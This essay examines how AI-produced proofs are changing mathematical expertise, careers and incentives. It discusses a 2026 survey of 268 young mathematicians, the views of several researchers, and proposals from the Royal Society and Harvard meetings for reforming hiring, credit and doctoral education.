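Gowers didn't know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes over 200 years earlier, and he still benefited from struggling with it. AI removes much of the reward for such struggle, but a student could probably learn as much from a problem that AI solved last week, provided the student resisted looking up the answer.

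Nguyen objects that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully digested, and that expertise is always selective. Both points are true, and they make the case for understanding every AI proof look weak, but they don't show that someone can become an expert without digesting any theorems.

Young mathematicians disagree about how AI affects their understanding. In the survey, one compared an AI proof to a solid bridge between two mountain peaks, crossed by someone who has never touched the rock in the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. Another had begun asking AI to break papers down step by step and felt that working through them alone got harder each time. Others said AI had freed them from minor details to think about the larger argument. These impressions come from a few months of use, and a real decline in expertise would take years to show up.

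The claim about rewards has better support. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich whose reply appeared in Proofs and Prompts alongside Nguyen's, notes that departments count papers and citations and that committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan thinks the twenty-five Fields Medalists wasted a chance to press those institutions to change.

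The survey suggests that some doctoral students feel pressure to use AI. One avoids it in order to learn, but sees classmates who use it publish more. Another's advisor expects students to use AI heavily, which leaves less time to learn slowly.

Both Nguyen and Juhász reply that progress often makes skills obsolete. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem, and now a satellite receiver does it for people with no expertise. Juhász imagines a coachman who objects to the first cars by arguing that travel is really about the journey. But a student who takes the answer from an AI tool loses practice, while a passenger loses nothing by taking a car. Satellite navigation also still needs engineers who understand clocks and orbits. If mathematics goes the same way, it will have fewer experts but still need some.

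It is much less clear whether they would disappear altogether. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, thinks human understanding could well stall by default if universities don't adapt, but he expects them to. Gowers's pandemic comparison also leaves out his own expectation that AI will become very good at explaining mathematics. Survivors could revive the subject faster with such a teacher than with only a library. They would still need a reason to spend years learning it, so it matters what people now in training intend to do.

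### A survey of 268 young mathematicians

Brandenberger and colleagues, three early-career mathematicians at MIT, thought that famous professors with secure jobs were doing most of the talking. They first surveyed MIT's mathematics graduate students, then ran a wider survey from September 17 to October 8, 2026. Colleagues at other universities forwarded the wider survey to department mailing lists, and it also spread through group chats and word of mouth. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs.

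Of the 266 people who answered the question, 186 (69.9%) said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to continue in academic mathematics.

People chose whether to respond, and worried people may have been more likely to. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the result can't be corrected using a response rate, but a rough calculation shows how much this bias could matter. If people whose chances had fallen were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be about 54%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 44%. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the problem would be small only if participation were very lopsided.

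The question also asked only about the direction of change, so a student who went from 90% sure of staying to 85% counts the same as one who went from 90% to 10%. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI released its 722 papers on October 6, so opinions may have shifted since. The survey's organizers call it an informal temperature check and warn against using it to make statements about "what mathematicians believe".

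The organizers also asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion" became the main creative task. They published a random selection of about half the written answers, in which several people were unhappy with the idea. One didn't think the job would be very pleasant. Another suspected that people with tenure were leading the conversation, and couldn't imagine anyone paying for digestion on a large scale. A third asked the organizers to stop using the word "digestion", which they blamed on AI companies' social media accounts.

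Not everyone minded. One respondent hoped that universities would start hiring people who can explain difficult ideas clearly. Another cared more about learning the answers, however they were found, than about making discoveries.

The answers about motivation are similarly mixed. One person spent two weeks proving a lemma, but the proof was wrong, and AI then immediately found a much shorter one. This person has given up on technical proofs and now concentrates on concepts, but does not know whether that is good or bad. Another felt discouraged from at least two projects because a model might solve a public conjecture after a person had already spent two months on it. Someone who has become more productive with AI has also become more pessimistic about the future, for the same reason.

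Many respondents worried about unequal access to computing, and this concern extends to jobs as well as research. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI tokens for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Another thought AI could be a great tool for mathematics if, among other conditions, access were limited to professional academics and others who could use it responsibly. That rule might protect students from competition, but could have kept Liam Price from trying problem 1196.

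### Did the old system choose the right people?

Some people who care about expertise don't want to protect the system that has selected experts until now. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a senior researcher affiliated with Lille University who works in Austria, describes that system in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026). She says a mathematical career requires resources, reputation, a network and good ideas, in that order of importance.

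She defines resources as time, money, a library, administrative help and now good AI models. In her account, connections, reputation and resources can make up for a lack of ideas. A well-connected person hears other people's ideas, a good reputation makes it easier to take one unnoticed, and money pays for students or AI agents to generate more.

When OpenAI released its papers in October, she felt "an immense sense of relief", because she expected publication counts to stop mattering and hoped to have time to think deeply again. One survey respondent feared instead that committees would expect dozens of papers from every applicant. Who is right depends on whether committees ignore publication counts or expect higher ones when papers become easy to produce.

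Tumpach's claim about reputation fits the experiments where reviewers judged a paper differently depending on the author's name, though none of those reviewers was assessing mathematics. Her exact ranking is a personal judgment. Ideas can sometimes come first, as when the *Annals* accepted Yitang Zhang's paper in three weeks even though he had little reputation among specialists. She could fairly answer that people remember Zhang because such cases are so rare.

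She thinks AI could expose biased citation. Authors often fail to cite relevant work, and she believes this mostly hurts people who lack money, reputation or connections. A model can search across fields and find the same idea expressed in different vocabulary.

AI has found overlooked papers, as it did for the Erdős problems. But the ten results OpenAI released in August missed important earlier work, so a capable model doesn't guarantee good citations. A missing reference isn't proof of bias, since the author may never have seen the paper or may have cited a clearer one. To show bias, someone would have to compare how often authors overlook equally relevant papers by well-known and little-known people. A model could do that across thousands of papers, but if it learned relevance from existing citations, it might repeat any bias in them.

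Tumpach accepts that models are biased, but thinks their biases differ from people's, so using both models and people would reduce the biases of each. This works only to the extent that their biases differ, which someone would have to test.

She also wants to use AI to detect impostors, such as authors whose abstracts promise results that their papers never prove. Using a model to compare an abstract with the paper's theorems is sensible, but it can raise false alarms, which is why Frank Calegari disregarded AI reports of errors in Masullo's draft. An outsider with odd vocabulary, like Kurt Heegner, might do worse in this screening than an impostor who writes smoothly. Authors could avoid much of this danger by running the check themselves before publishing, as Tumpach recommends for finding mistakes.

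Her simplest proposal is that every paper disclose all the resources behind it, not just the computing. In her own post, she discloses that she has no professional AI account. She also explains that her permanent position is in a different country from her family, so she lives on a competitive scholarship in a temporary position. A committee that read such statements could at least avoid mistaking a well-funded mathematician for a more talented one.

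### Who will do mathematics

Some people expect mathematics to need more experts. In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers and Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia discuss the rumor that "math is solved" and consider a world in which AI may surpass people at essentially every technical task. Kontorovich expects that even then, people will still do mathematics for money and universities will want to hire more mathematicians.

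He is right only if employers value someone who understands a theorem even when a machine could have supplied it. Entry would widen beyond universities only if strong models also stayed cheap and somebody read what strangers produced with them. The amateurs who solved Erdős problems had cheap models and people who read their work, but getting a theorem accepted is still far from being paid to do mathematics.

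Dividing mathematicians by computing budget would require much less change. Several of the survey's respondents fear this division, and resources already come first in Tumpach's ranking. It would happen if the strongest models stayed expensive or private while committees went on counting results, and both conditions largely hold now.

Gowers has suggested that future research mathematicians might select from many AI results and write books about them. Such a profession could easily be smaller than today's. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint* (tasmin), a mathematical blogger predicts that early-career mathematicians will leave in large numbers within five years if reasonable professional norms don't emerge quickly. Those who stayed could make a living by explaining results only if they remained better at it than AI and somebody paid them. Gowers doubts that people will stay better than AI for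 long, and the survey's respondents doubt that there will be money for this work.

Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, are more hopeful about this kind of work. They borrow Tao's description of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and doctoral programs developed to reward proofs when they were scarce. Once proofs are plentiful, Brune and van Erven expect mathematicians to spend more time explaining results, exploring the mathematics around them and building shared libraries. They insist that people must still judge a result's value and take responsibility for its correctness, which is a reason to keep some experts but doesn't establish how many are needed.

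Mathematics could also become mainly a pastime, as it was for Pierre de Fermat, who worked as a magistrate. Gowers imagines AI teaching each person the pieces of mathematics that suit them, and regrets that people would lose the pleasure of discussing a shared subject. A survey respondent likewise expects interests to splinter, as television audiences did when they moved from four channels to YouTube. Amateur mathematics would replace the profession only if universities stopped paying mathematicians and AI took over most of their teaching as well as their research.

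Some people would carry on without AI in any of these futures. In *Where I stand on AI*, Lazić says he uses no AI in his research and won't referee papers that a machine wrote, because he thinks mathematics, like literature, has to come from humans. Juhász thinks human proofs could keep a value of their own, as handmade goods do. Handmade goods, however, support far fewer workers than they did before factories.

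### Changing how departments hire and teach

On October 29, 2026, the Royal Society in London brought together more than 300 mathematicians and others to discuss how to respond to AI. Over 750 more followed online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026). Ben Green of Oxford, who organized the meeting with Jonathan Keating, saw potential for a golden age but warned that "much of what we value is under threat". Speakers discussed recognition, publishing and early-career researchers. The society presents its summary of the meeting as a range of views, in a description quoted in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026).

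The October summit at Harvard made more specific recommendations a week earlier. Harvard CMSA wants departments to give explicit credit for good questions, exposition, and work on formal proofs and shared resources. It also wants them to credit independently found proofs and real partial progress, even if AI has produced the same thing. Applicants might submit explanatory videos, and departments might let them leave future plans out of their research statements, which would presumably spare students from sharing unfinished ideas with strangers.

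One recommendation is that a paper using a theorem should cite whichever account of it helps the reader most. Today the citation usually goes to whoever proved the theorem first. If authors followed the recommendation, a postdoc who wrote the clearest explanation would earn citations, which committees already count.

Etingof and Gerovitch have a good reason to prefer talks and oral examinations, because a model can write an application's papers and its explanations too. Each kind of evidence has its own weakness:

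| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| List of papers | results | a model may have found them |
| Written explanation | clarity and taste | a model may have written it |
| Video | ability to present an argument | the speaker may have memorized a script |
| Talk with questions | understanding | it favors confident speakers and people who get invited |
| Long oral examination | depth and breadth | examiners see who the candidate is |
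| Letter of recommendation | how someone works over years | it depends on whom the applicant knows |

Oral examinations are also slow. If 300 people applied for a post and three professors spent an hour with each, the examinations would take 900 hours, or more than 22 weeks of one person's full-time work. A department would more likely examine perhaps ten people, chosen from their papers and letters, so the examination would improve the final decision but leave shortlisting much as it is. Several universities could share the work by accepting the same examination. If they opened it to anyone, it might help people without a degree or a well-known supervisor.

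Reformers also have to decide what to do about people who refuse to use AI. The blogger tasmin argues that the current system penalizes mathematicians with serious ethical objections to AI companies. The Harvard summit called for keeping room for contributions that don't depend on AI, and Etingof and Gerovitch would respect the choice to work without it. A committee can accommodate these mathematicians fairly easily if it rewards understanding, but one that counts theorems would have to ask how each applicant got them.

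Teachers have a similar problem earlier on. IMA's *A Mathematical Sciences Curriculum in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a June meeting at University College London, where between 55 and 60 people from 23 organizations discussed what a mathematics degree is for, now that AI can do much of the usual coursework. The report includes mathematical exposition among the tasks that AI could increasingly do, so replacing problem sets with essays won't solve much unless departments also ask students about what they wrote.

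Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard in September and drew up recommendations for doctoral programs, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026). Graduate students and postdocs spoke to them on a panel, but the listed participants were established mathematicians. Some survey respondents had complained that people with secure jobs were deciding what the next generation should enjoy doing.

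One of those respondents wants advisors to give students suitable small projects even if ChatGPT could finish them. The respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. The respondent learned a lot from the work, and the older student became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Gowers's childhood experiments with cubes suggest that students would still learn something from such projects. But a doctorate normally requires a new result, and a journal may not accept one that a model can produce in an hour.

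A department could accept a thesis that explains a proof found by AI, then test the student's understanding in a demanding oral defense. A student who wrote about problem 1196, for instance, might have to explain why random paths give a better bound than always dividing by the largest prime factor. Someone who had only pasted the problem into a model probably couldn't answer. An amateur who had spent months studying the proof might answer well, but the department would have to be willing to examine someone it hadn't admitted.
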